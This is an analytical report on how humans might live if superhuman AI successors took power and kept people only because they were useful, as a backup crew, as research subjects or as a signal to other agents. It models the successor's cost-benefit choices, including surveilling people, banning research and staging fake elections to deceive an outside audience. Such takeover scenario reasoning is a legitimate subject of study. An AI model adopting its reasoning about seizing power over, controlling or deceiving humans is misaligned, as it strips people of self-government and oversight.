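# What human life would be like if AI successors kept humanity only because it was useful to them

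## What does it mean to keep humanity for instrumental reasons, and what should the result be compared with?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than humans might one day replace humanity as the most powerful agents on Earth. Most writers on this prospect ask whether people would survive. A few argue that they might, because a system with no affection for people could still find them useful. In this report, a successor is such a system or a civilisation of such systems, and the kept population is the humans it keeps alive. Showing that a successor would need people does not show how those people would live.

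### Hens and dogs

Keeping something for an instrumental reason means keeping it because it serves another of the keeper's goals. Final concern means caring about something for its own sake, even if only slightly.

A farmer who keeps a hen for her eggs has an instrumental reason to feed her, house her and treat some of her illnesses, since a starved or sick hen lays badly. This gives the farmer no reason to provide comforts that don't affect her laying, and the reason to care for her ends when she stops laying or when eggs from the shop become cheaper than her feed. Someone who loves an old dog, by contrast, still pays the vet after the dog has stopped guarding or fetching anything.

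Real cases are often mixed. Some people name their hens and let them die of old age, and some abandon a dog once its company bores them. The difference between the two motives would show if the animal stopped being useful but still cost as much to keep. A keeper with final concern for the animal would go on paying, up to some price, while a keeper without it would stop.

Keeping humanity for instrumental reasons need not be cruel. If contented hens laid best, a farmer who cared only about eggs would want contented hens. How well the hens live depends on how egg production works, which nobody arranged for their benefit. In the same way, how well people lived would depend on which conditions made them most useful to the AI successors.

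This section assumes that the successor holds decisive power, so no human government, army or alliance could stop it, escape its reach or make it keep a promise. In the pure case, the successor also does not value humans for their own sake at all. This is a simplification, because a system that people built, and that learned from what they wrote, might care about them a little, and even a little care from something so rich could do a lot for them. The pure case isolates what humans would get from being useful alone.

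Three kinds of usefulness come up most often.

- Backup value is the use of living humans for recovery if the successor's own systems fail.
- Information value is what the successor can learn from observing living humans or experimenting on them.
- Signalling value is what the successor gains when other agents (rival AI systems, say, or aliens) see that it spared its makers.

Each would make its own demands on how many people the successor kept and in what state.

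### Where the question comes from

The comparison with pets goes back at least to *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach also talked to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Darrach described the worry that a computer in charge of a national economy or a nuclear defence system might come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. In his account, Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. The article then gives the famous line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

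It is uncertain whether Minsky said this. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected complaints about Darrach's article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him, and in a later interview he called one of them, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The rebuttal might show whether Minsky also denied the remark about pets, but Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy in 2016. American Heritage (2001) gives a gloomier version, in which Minsky predicted in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets",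 but an article printed 34 years after the event is weak support. It is safest to treat the remark as a saying attributed to Minsky.

Comparing humans to pets is hopeful. People mostly keep pets because they like them, so a successor that kept humans as pets would probably care about them at least partly for their own sake. Humans kept only because they were useful would be more like a hen kept for its eggs.

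*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, lays out twelve possible outcomes of the attempt to build superintelligent AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or so. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The summary doesn't give the AI's motive, and zoo animals live differently depending on whether they are kept for study, display or conservation. Usefulness alone doesn't imply that only some people would remain or that they would be miserable, since a successor might well learn more from people who were not in despair. In Tegmark's "protector god" scenario, by contrast, the AI aims at human happiness as a final concern and intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny.

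*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) is the first long attempt among these to argue the question from the successor's side. Alexey Turchin of the Foundation Science for Life Extension drafted it in 2017 and revised it in 2021. He addresses the AI directly, especially what he calls a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He offers around forty arguments for sparing humanity, most of which follow the pattern of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs a modest certain gain. For instance, the AI might be inside a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats its makers. He adds that extermination is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can kill them later if a reason appears, though this argument holds only while the AI is unsure what use people are to it.

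Turchin also estimates that a bare space habitat would take ten tons of material per person, or roughly 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much. Housing everyone would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system, and even a slight use for people could outweigh the value of their atoms. But a successor could use even less matter by keeping fewer people. By Turchin's figures, a small group would need only one base of several thousand tons or less, and a few milligrams of advanced computing matter could store the information about humans with nobody alive. A successor that wanted only what the small group could supply would have no reason to keep billions of people.

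His accounting can be written as a sum:

*Value of preserving humans = value of satisfying any owners of a simulation + value of other uses of humans + value of keeping an acausal deal − value of permanently removing the risk humans pose − value of their atoms and habitat*

(An acausal deal is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can each work out what the other would do.) If the total stays above zero, the AI keeps some humans alive. How well they live affects the total only through its other terms, for instance if the owners of the simulation happen to care about it. Turchin asks for more than survival. He wants the AI to imitate a benevolent one, and suggests that a millionth of its resources would be enough. He also relays a Reddit user's list of comparisons, in which humans become wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets. These would be very different lives, and the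 total could be positive for any of them. Turchin puts the chance that such a message would turn an unsafe AI into a safer one at around 1%.

In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published an open letter to a future superintelligence, a shorter appeal that draws on Turchin throughout. They assume that the superintelligence neither loves nor hates humanity. Their reasons for keeping humanity include that people might prove useful later, that other AI systems or aliens might trust a machine that had respected its makers, and that there might be a hidden trap. They say that keeping people in a state no worse than today's would take very few resources. One commenter on the letter was not sure that any of its arguments would encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living, meaning lives with more good than bad for the people living them.

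The appeal was serious. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, published the same year, Miller (2023) cautiously put humanity's chances of survival at between 10 and 40%. He thought the best hope was that even AI systems whose goals did not match human ones might find it useful to preserve people and share a small part of the universe's resources with them.

### What counts as doing well

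Whether a kept population would do well depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call welfare. They defend three main theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so someone who wants a faithful partner and doesn't know they are being cheated on is worse off than they feel. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

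In ordinary circumstances the theories largely agree, because people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. A successor with decisive power could create circumstances in which the theories disagree, by making people cheerful chemically or raising them to want only what it planned to supply.

Freedom also has several senses. Non-interference means that nobody prevents you from acting. Non-domination means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A dog free to roam a kind owner's house faces little interference, but its owner still dominates it. Self-government is a population's ability to decide its own laws and direction.

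### The comparison

The verdict depends heavily on what the result is compared with. Compared with extinction, almost any tolerable life looks like a success. The open letter sets a higher bar, a state no worse than today's, but today's world includes a great deal of misery and a future that people can still improve, and a successor might remove both. The more demanding standard is a good human future, meaning the outcome people could reasonably hope for if they kept control of their affairs and managed them fairly well. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to make each of his scenarios sound as positive as possible and still had misgivings about all of them.

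Six measures cover most of what people want from such a future. Each one fails in at least one of Tegmark's scenarios, as Conn briefly summarizes them.

| Measure | What it asks | A scenario that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | How many humans are alive, and for how long? | "Descendants": AIs replace humans, who get a graceful exit |
| Welfare | How well do their lives go for them? | "Zookeeper": the remaining humans lament their fate |
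| Individual freedom | Does each person have non-interference and non-domination? | "1984": a human-led surveillance state bans certain research |
| Self-government | Do people decide their own laws and direction? | "Benevolent dictator": an AI runs society under strict rules |
| True knowledge of one's situation | Do people know who holds power over them, and why they are alive? | "Protector god": the AI hides so well that many doubt it exists |
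| Room to grow | Can knowledge, numbers and ways of life go on developing? | "Gatekeeper": an AI blocks technological progress forever |

The usual argument for wanting all six is that a high score on some of them does not make up for a very low score on another. The protector god's subjects may be as happy as anyone could be, but many readers will still feel that something has gone wrong, because the subjects are mistaken about the most important fact about their world. Room to grow matters for a similar reason. A common definition of existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A comfortable standstill that nobody could ever end might meet the second part of that definition.

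The measures also support one another. A population that governs itself can respond to falling welfare instead of just hoping that it improves. But voting decides very little if voters don't know who really rules them. Even someone who cares only about welfare therefore has some reason to care about the other measures, because they help protect it.

Many philosophers would still shorten this list. Hedonists accept welfare but treat freedom, self-government and knowledge as means to it, so in their view a ruler who reliably made people happy without them would have taken nothing that mattered in itself. People who judge governments only by results take a similar view of self-government, and most of the people living under Tegmark's benevolent dictator agree with them. Philosophers also disagree about whether the number of people matters. Total utilitarians, who add up welfare across everyone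 who ever lives, count a small population as an enormous loss. Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist lose nothing. Some also doubt that room to grow matters, including anyone who sees nothing to regret in a settled life that is good in each generation and much the same in the next.

These disagreements are a reason to keep the six scores separate. Combining them into a single total would require weighing, say, happiness against self-government, and there is no agreed way to do that. With separate scores, a hedonist can look at welfare and ignore most of the others, and someone who thinks that a happy and ignorant population has lost something can see how much it has lost.

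## What would each reason require of the people it keeps?

The six scores would depend on what the successor wanted people for. If it wanted a crew to restart its machines, it would need skilled adults who could cope alone. If it wanted a specimen of human society, it might prefer people who had never heard of the successor.

### Enough people to start again

A backup is useful only in disasters that it survives. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse, either of which could wreck electronics without harming human brains. (A. Nobody thinks extinction is far more likely, and expects people to be at best an extra backup alongside the AI's own.) After such a disaster, people would have to feed themselves, repair what they could and get the successor running again. The population would also have to last, because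 the disaster might come next year or in ten thousand years.

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of people that can persist for a chosen time at a chosen level of risk, so there is no single figure for how many would be needed.

In a small closed group, people soon have only relatives to marry, and their children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. Geneticists call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression. The group also loses variants by chance when the few people who carry them have no children, a process called genetic drift.

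A head count overstates how well a group resists these losses, because children and old people don't breed, and some adults have six children while others have none. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, written Ne. *Evolutionary history of a Scottish harbour seal population* defines it as the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one.

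The rate of loss follows from a simple piece of counting. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so Ne people carry 2Ne copies. Two copies picked at random from the next generation have a 1 in 2Ne chance of descending from the same parental copy. That is also the fraction of the remaining diversity that disappears in each generation, so the share left after t generations is

*(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t*

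With an Ne of 50, a population loses 1% of its remaining diversity per generation. After 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, it has roughly 37% of what it started with. With an Ne of 500, the loss is 0.1% per generation, and about 90% remains after 100 generations. The formula leaves out new mutations, which slowly restore some diversity.

Conservation biologists know these two numbers as the 50/500 rule, which Franklin proposed in 1980. An Ne of 50 is supposed to prevent inbreeding depression in the short term, which *What can livestock breeders learn from conservation genetics and vice versa?* puts at five generations. An Ne of 500 is supposed to preserve the ability to adapt in the long term. According to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook want to double both numbers, while Jamieson and Allendorf think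 the original ones are sufficient. Even the doubled lower figure is meant only to limit the loss of fitness to 10% over five generations, according to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*.

An effective population size (Ne) of 500 usually requires far more than 500 individuals. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* reports that effective size averages about a tenth of the head count across 102 species. At that ratio, an Ne of 500 would require about 5,000 individuals.

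A successor could manage with fewer people by deciding who had children. If every couple had exactly two, genetic drift would slow and Ne could rise to almost twice the number of breeding adults. Farmers already maintain livestock breeds with a low Ne. Hardly any breeds reach 1,000, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, and Swedish Mountain cattle stand at around 130. The successor could also store frozen eggs and sperm, but a freezer might fail in the same disaster as everything else, so keeping the diversity in living people would be safer.

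The closest estimates for a kept population come from researchers who plan voyages to other stars, since a starship's crew is also a closed group that nobody can rescue. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, the anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) concluded that 14,000 to 44,000 people could make a journey of about 150 years, or five generations, in good health. His preferred figure was 40,000, with an effective population of 23,400, which allows for at least one severe catastrophe.

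In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) estimated that a 6,300-year journey could start with just 98 people. Their program simulated each voyage year by year, randomly determining who paired up, died, was infertile or became pregnant. In year 2,500 of each voyage, a plague-like disaster killed 30% of those aboard. They ran 100 voyages for each crew size. About half succeeded with 50 founders, between 94 and 98% with 68, and all of them with 98.

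That small number depends on strict rules about births. The simulated ship holds 500 people. When the total reaches 450, nobody may conceive until deaths bring it down again. Below that level, women have an average of three children, always between the ages of 32 and 40 and never with a relative. Marin and Beluffi also tried a fixed rule of about two children per woman, born when she was between 35 and 40. Under that rule, a crew of 150 died out after a tenth of the journey, and even a crew of 14,000 died out around year 1,300.

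The figure of 98 is not necessarily safe, because a hundred successes in a hundred attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Marin and Beluffi also note that their program ignores mutation, selection and drift, the last of which is the loss that the formula above measures. As a rough estimate, if the 450 people aboard had the same ratio of effective to total population as Smith's crew, and a generation took 36 years, they would lose nearly 30% of their diversity before they arrived.

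Smith and Marin later worked together on a review, *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which traces the gap between the two estimates mostly to different aims. Marin was looking for the smallest crew that could work at all. Smith wanted at least 10,000 people to set out because he expected that catastrophe would sooner or later strike a group with nowhere else to go. The review accepts that a few hundred people could survive with clever mating rules but calls such numbers precarious. It recommends villages of about 1,000 people, which can exchange marriage partners and, in bad times, quarantine themselves. A successor that wanted a backup would have the same reason to spread people out.

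Keeping people as a backup would require a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of them for breeding. Even 44,000 is only about one in every 180,000 people alive today.

### People who could and would restart it

Knowing how to repair the successor is a harder requirement. Hein and colleagues list dozens of early farming villages, which averaged about 1,100 inhabitants and made most of what they needed. None could have made a computer chip. The same review estimates that keeping a giant starship 99.99% reliable would mean replacing three components every second, far too fast for the crew to do by hand. A civilisation of AI systems would presumably be more complicated than a ship, so caretakers who had to run it manually would probably fail.

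The number of people a backup needs therefore depends on the job. A few hundred trained people might be enough to throw switches and fit spare parts from a protected store. Rebuilding an electronics industry from raw materials would take a whole economy, but a successor whose data was safe in a vault might be willing to wait for one to develop. A group of 10,000 that grew by 2% a year would pass ten million in about 350 years. Throughout that time, the group would have to remember what the vault was for. Hein and colleagues suggest that longer isolation requires a larger population to keep the necessary skills alive. This makes sense, because a skill that only three people have can be lost if they die before teaching it to anyone else.

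Being kept as a backup would therefore have some attractive consequences for people. If the successor failed, people who relied on it for food, power and medicine would fail too, so a sensible successor would want them to have their own farms, workshops and doctors. They would need good health, technical education and practice in solving problems that nobody had set for them. They would also need some way of making decisions together, because nobody would be there to give them orders after the successor failed.

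People kept as caretakers would not necessarily be free when they weren't working. According to A. Nobody, an AI that kept them would hold their numbers to a minimum, watch them closely and shape their culture so that life without the AI seemed terrifying. It would keep them comfortable, because discontented people are a risk, and it would avoid genetically engineering them for obedience, because that might damage their ability to improvise. In A. Nobody's view, limits on having children would be the weak point of such a society, since people have often resisted them, and using drugs to suppress the wish for children might also make people worse at their job.

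People who cannot imagine life without the AI would have a strong motive to repair it, but they might be too frightened and dependent to manage. A. Nobody sees part of the problem and warns that too much control could make the caretakers useless. A successor would have to balance how easy the population was to rule against how well it could act alone.

The successor would also have to consider what people would do once they were suddenly free, since nothing would force them to switch it back on. They might do so because they feared hardship or believed a false story about what the machines did. The kindest solution would be to treat people so well that they wanted the successor back even when they knew the truth. This is probably the best reason to expect that people kept as a backup would have decent lives, but it depends on the successor trusting them to be grateful. It might decide that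 conditioning them was safer.

If AI successors kept people as a backup, it wouldn't matter for that purpose whether people wrote novels, were happier than a good worker needs to be, or lived in a society that ever changed. But it would rule out keeping everyone sedated or keeping only a handful of survivors in a single building.

### People to watch and people to test

Turchin suggests that an AI successor might study the human past to predict what kinds of AI other civilisations had built, and so what it might meet in space. Humans are the only known biological species that has come close to building its successor.

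One way AI successors could study humanity is to leave it alone and watch. People behave differently when they know they are being watched, so the AIs would have reason to hide. The inhabitants might hold real elections, start real businesses and have real revolutions without interference, but they would not know the main fact of their lives, that AIs were keeping them for study.

An observer would also have a reason not to relieve hardship. If the successor wanted to know how societies respond to epidemics, curing the disease would ruin the study. Similar reasoning led American doctors in the Tuskegee study to leave men's syphilis untreated. If the successor wanted to know how a species comes to build AI, it might prefer people who lived as they did in 1950, with the medicine of the time, and it might stop the study when they came close to building AI. Such a population could be well off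 or badly off by historical standards, and the observer would have no reason to prefer either.

A successor that kept people for experiments would have reason to control their lives. To find out what causes what, a researcher has to make groups differ in one respect and keep them alike in others. A successor might separate twins at birth, give neighbouring towns different constitutions or raise children under rules it had designed. People might enjoy a trial of better ways to teach mathematics, but nobody would enjoy a trial of how long people keep hoping in a famine. In both cases, the successor would decide where people lived and what happened to them, which leaves little room for individual freedom and less for self-government. It might tell them the truth if knowing it didn't affect the result.

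Neither method obviously needs billions of people. Suppose the successor wants to know what share of humans would accept some offer, and it tries the offer on n people chosen at random. The typical sampling error is at most

*0.5/√n*

and it reaches that maximum when the true share is one half. With 100 people the error is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 it is 0.5 points, and another tenfold improvement takes a million people. Keeping all eight billion would cut the error to about 0.0006 points, and it is hard to think of a question about human nature that needs such precision.

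The formula assumes that each person is a separate piece of evidence, which is false for questions about societies. Ten thousand people who share a government are only one example of how a government works. To learn how often societies of that size fall into civil war, the successor might want a thousand such societies, or ten million people, which would still be a small fraction of humanity.

Sampling is also a poor way to find things that almost never happen. Chakrabarti (2025), in an updated version of the 2023 open letter, argues that a few people among many billions produce insights and works unlike anything before them, while the rest sustain the civilisation in which those few can appear. He adds that an AI might benefit from preserving a way of thinking that differs from its own.

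As an invented example, if one person in ten million were capable of such an achievement, a generation of eight billion would include about 800 of them. A population of 10,000 would produce one every 1,000 generations on average, or about every 30,000 years, and that person might have no teacher, rival or instrument.

This version of the information reason would also favour freedom, and it comes closer to a good human future than any other version. The successor could learn how people respond to a loss by studying a sample of them, but it couldn't sample next century's ideas because they don't exist yet. If it steered people towards what it expected, it would mostly get its own ideas back. It would do better with a large, educated population that could argue, travel and try things that looked foolish.

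The successor would have to want human novelty in particular, and have no other source of it that took fewer resources. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that valued interesting minds could almost always use the same matter and energy to build minds that interested it more. If it cared about history, it could preserve human brains or keep a digital record. It might occasionally run emulations (working computer copies of people's minds) under controlled conditions.

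That objection is strongest against historical interest, because a good enough record might replace the people. It is weaker against open-ended culture. A record of Vienna in 1780 doesn't contain the music its children will write, and perhaps the only way to hear that music is to let them grow up. But they could grow up as emulations. The successor would need living people only if emulations were less faithful or took more resources to sustain, and given a successor's abilities, I would not count on either being true for long.

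### Who is looking, and what can they see?

Signalling value depends on an audience, which could be aliens, rival AI systems or, as Chakrabarti suggests, agents that the successor itself creates. Aliens might already know about humans from decades of radio signals, and might be able to tell the original population from people the successor had recreated after killing the rest. What people would get from being kept as a signal depends on what the audience could observe and what it cared about.

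An audience that checked only whether humans had survived would be the easiest to satisfy. From a great distance, it might look for radio broadcasts, city lights or traces of farming in the atmosphere. A few thousand people could produce these signs whether they lived well or badly, and a machine could probably fake them without any people.

If the audience could measure contentment, the successor would have a reason to make people content by whatever means worked. Good medicine and pleasant homes might be enough, but so might drugs, or raising children to want very little. An audience that looked only at smiles and brain scans would have no grounds for objecting to any of these methods.

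An audience that checked freedom by human standards would ask harder questions, such as whether people can criticise the successor in public, whether they have ever refused it something and got their way, and whether they know why they are alive. To pass, the successor would have to either grant real liberties or stage a free society for visitors who might question people in private and compare their answers with old broadcasts. If the visitors were thorough enough, granting the liberties might be easier than faking them.

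Distance would help people a little. Observers 1,000 light years away see Earth as it was 1,000 years ago, and the successor might not know that they existed. Since it couldn't tell when it was being watched, it would have a reason to treat people well all the time. But that reason holds only if observers can see how people are treated.

It is less clear why a powerful audience would care. An AI that had disposed of its own makers might see nothing admirable in sparing them. Even a friendly audience might be hard to impress, because a signal is convincing only if an untrustworthy agent would have to sacrifice too much to copy it. If a successor with the resources of a solar system kept a few thousand people comfortable, it would show only that it had plenty to spare. Treating people lavishly or keeping an inconvenient promise would be better evidence that it could be trusted.

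The agents that a successor creates might be its most demanding audience. Chakrabarti argues that a successor could help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators by sparing humanity, and that this norm would then protect it from its own creations. Those creations might also wonder what would happen to them once they were obsolete. Kindness to useful people would not reassure them. They would want to see the successor treat people well after it had no other use for them, so it would have to behave like a keeper with final concern.

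Signalling can also turn into trade. Turchin suggests that an AI might keep some humans as an asset, either to sell one day to a benevolent AI or to exchange information about them with aliens. The seller would then care about their condition only as much as it expected the buyer to. A buyer that wanted only information might accept a copy of the data instead of living people.

### People whose opinions count

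A successor might also keep people as independent judges, to check whether it had understood a human idea such as fairness or to learn how biological minds would react to its plans. This use would require, more directly than any other, that people know the truth about the matter in question and be free to disagree without suffering for it, because a judge who always agrees provides no information.

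However, the successor might need only a small panel. By the arithmetic above, a few thousand people would be enough to answer most questions of opinion, and everyone else could live under quite different rules. The successor could also ask for an honest verdict and then ignore it, so being worth consulting would give people a voice but leave them far from governing themselves.

### Nothing that could threaten the keeper

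A successor would not want people to endanger it, whatever it kept them for. With decisive power, it would have little to fear from guns or riots. The more serious danger would be people building another AI, sabotaging something fragile or helping a rival from elsewhere.

If keeping people added even a one-in-a-billion chance that the successor would lose everything, they would have to be worth more to it than a billionth of all it could lose. The writer A. Nobody worries that a ruthlessly optimising AI might refuse to accept any such risk, in which case it wouldn't keep anyone, however useful they were.

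Short of that, the successor could watch for dangerous research and forbid or quietly prevent work on AI, advanced chips and perhaps spaceflight. It might also prefer a small population, because there would be fewer people to watch.

These precautions would interfere most with keeping people as a backup, since an engineer who can rebuild a data centre can also put a different AI in it. The successor might respond by dividing the knowledge among villages or locking the manuals in a vault that opened only after it had failed. If the successor kept people to observe them, monitoring would add almost no work, because it would be watching anyway, but a ceiling would cut off the part of human culture that was hardest to predict. If it wanted to advertise how free its people were, visible guards would undermine the message.

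The severity of the restrictions would depend on how secure the successor felt. Turchin points out that an AI that had made itself indestructible would have no reason to fear human weapons, and so wouldn't need to kill people in self-defence. The same argument supports leaving them mostly alone. A secure successor might ban a few technologies and let people do as they liked with medicine, music and their own laws. That would be a much better life than constant supervision in a small compound. But the successor would probably still ban building minds as powerful as its own. That ban would have no natural end, because people would still be just as able to break it thousands of years later.

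The table sets these requirements against the six measures. Its last column applies whatever the successor wanted people for.

| Measure | Backup | Observation | Experiment | Signalling | Preventing threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Hundreds to tens of thousands for breeding; more for complex skills | Thousands for most questions; perhaps billions for rare achievements | Enough to fill each group | As many as the audience looks for | Favours fewer |
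| Welfare | Healthy and willing enough to work in a crisis | Whatever it would have been without help | Depends on the question | Matters if the audience checks it | Favours calm, by comfort or by drugs |
| Individual freedom | Practical independence, but controlled births | Little interference | Very little | Matters if the audience checks it | Constant monitoring |
| Self-government | Enough to act together when alone | Real in everyday affairs | Very little | Real or staged, depending on the inspection | No decisions that endanger the successor |
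| True knowledge of one's situation | Technical truth, perhaps with lies about the successor | Ruled out if knowing would change behaviour | Allowed if it doesn't affect the result | Needed if the audience can question people in private | Some dangerous facts kept secret |
| Room to grow | Unnecessary, provided skills survive | Needed for studying new culture; unwanted for studying the past | Unnecessary | Matters if the audience watches for long enough | A permanent ceiling on some technology |

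## Would a successor give people more than its purposes require?

The requirements in that table are minimums, and a successor could exceed them. If it kept 10,000 caretakers healthy enough to restart its machines, it could also give them concert halls, long holidays and a vote on their own laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think an AI with no concern for people would not provide such extras.

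### The cheapest way to get eggs

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's website. Some people hope that an AI will value something humans supply, such as art or truth, and so look after them. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, plans to make its AI care as much as possible about truth and curiosity. Because those words sound pleasant, Yudkowsky and Soares substitute a duller one, symmetry, and ask what an AI would do with people if it wanted as much symmetry as possible. Their argument has four steps.

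1. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and human factories turn out a lot of wheels, but the AI could arrange the same atoms into things more symmetrical than either.
2. Suppose the AI has such an odd idea of symmetry that only humans will do. The humans alive today still wouldn't be the most symmetrical ones possible, so it would clone the best specimen or engineer new ones.
3. Letting those humans wander about would be an expensive way to keep them. If it stored them compactly, it could afford more of them.
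4. The arrangement would last only until the AI found a substitute.

Egg farming shows what happens when the first step fails. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way of making eggs. But factory farm executives mainly wanted eggs, and the cheapest way to get them involved very unpleasant conditions for the hens. Farmers also bred hens that laid faster, and some modern meat chickens have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Cattle farmers decide which of their animals mate, and several companies are trying to make beef without cows. Where farms do treat chickens better, Yudkowsky and Soares credit people who care about chickens directly and have some power over the farms, rather than the desire for eggs.

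A second page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, applies the website's point about interesting minds to advice, arguing that AI minds designed to give it could offer more varied opinions than people do. In chess, a human and an AI playing together already do worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem."

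If a successor keeps people at all, it has failed to find a substitute for them, so the argument rests on the middle two steps. These steps are about probability. There are many ways to keep people, only a few of them are pleasant, and the one that takes the fewest resources is unlikely to be among those few. That is convincing when misery doesn't affect the product, as with a hen's eggs. It is weaker when what the successor wants from people requires good conditions. A frightened judge gives worse verdicts, and a demanding audience won't accept a caged population as free.

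Changing the people may be the most worrying step, because a successor could then give them less even for purposes that would otherwise require a lot. A successor that needed calm caretakers might find it easier to breed people who stayed calm in a dormitory than to build houses for its caretakers.

Which human quality the successor values also matters. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, hopes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might prize the human capacity to love, laugh and enjoy a meal. But he also recommends humility, because some people value sharks mainly for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns.

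### Where the improvements stop

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Let q stand for people's living conditions, R(q) for what the successor gains from people who live at that level, and C(q) for what the conditions cost it. The successor chooses q to make R(q) − C(q) as large as possible. If both change smoothly, it stops where

*R′(q) = C′(q)*

which is the point where the next small improvement would return exactly what it cost. Welfare appears nowhere in the formula. It rises as a by-product for as long as better conditions make people more useful.

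The table gives two invented examples, in arbitrary units per person per year. In one, the successor wants a backup crew, and in the other it wants to impress an audience that rewards freedom.

| Improvement | Cost | Return from a backup crew | Return from the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and shelter | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Medicine | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Company, safety and rest, to keep people calm | 4 | 12 | 6 |
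| Choice of home, job and partner | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Elections and open criticism of the successor | 6 | −2 | 15 |
| Care for people too old to work | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The backup crew would get only the first three improvements, those to health and calm, which use 19 units and return 142. Letting the crew choose their own homes and partners would lose the successor 2 units. Elections would lose it 8 units, of which 6 go to running them and 2 reflect the risk that a self-governing crew would vote not to do the job. The zero for old people is right only if the young work just as well when they know how they will be treated in old age.

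With the audience watching, people would also get their choices and elections, for a total cost of 28 and a return of 79, but the old would still go without.

However, the successor might prefer to fake the elections. Suppose that staging them uses 2 units, and that if the audience notices, the successor loses only the 15 units that elections earn. Real elections net 9 units. Staged ones net 15p − 2 on average, where p is the chance of fooling the audience, so the successor does better by cheating once p exceeds about 73%. If the audience withdrew every reward after catching a fake, that threshold would rise to about 95%. Harsher penalties could therefore protect people nearly as well as an audience that is better at spotting fakes.

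Now suppose that better technology lets the successor provide everything with a hundredth of the resources. The backup crew would get to choose their homes and partners, since those choices return 1 and now use only 0.03. But the old would still get nothing, and elections would still leave the successor worse off even if they used no resources at all. Better technology would therefore bring people everything that is slightly useful to the successor, but nothing that is useless to it or in its way.

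### How little it would cost

This matters because the most common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that treating people well would take almost none of a successor's resources. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort and very speculative. His estimates are shares of all the resources that the AIs could eventually reach in space. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of them. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters, perhaps while the oceans boiled outside, would take less than that. Keeping people only as uploads, another name for emulations, might take about a trillionth.

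For a successor, the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies move out of reach while it waits. Greenblatt expects that putting everyone in shelters would delay its industry by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Sparing the Earth and building more in space instead would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

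Vladimir Nesov, whose essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different route, says about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. In a comment, he estimates that one of them moves out of reach every few years. At that rate, a year's delay would lose less than one part in 4 billion of them, which fits Greenblatt's figure.

Once people were safe, providing the rest would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star for good would take far less than one part in 10^20 of total resources. Turchin also estimates that a space station with an apartment for everyone, which would be roomier than his bare habitat, would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. That is a billionth of the Earth, or roughly 700 tons per person.

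These figures are guesses about technology that nobody has built, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor before treating people well took a significant share of a successor's resources. Even so, the fact that it would take so little doesn't give a successor a reason to do it. A commenter on Nesov's essay repeats Yudkowsky's comparison of the sunlight that the Earth needs to a couple of dollars from a billionaire's fortune, which the billionaire wouldn't miss but still doesn't give you. The commenter adds that Jeff Bezos did pay to raise rocket engines from the Apollo 11 mission off the sea floor. The public may well be glad of the engines, but it had no say in his choice of gift.

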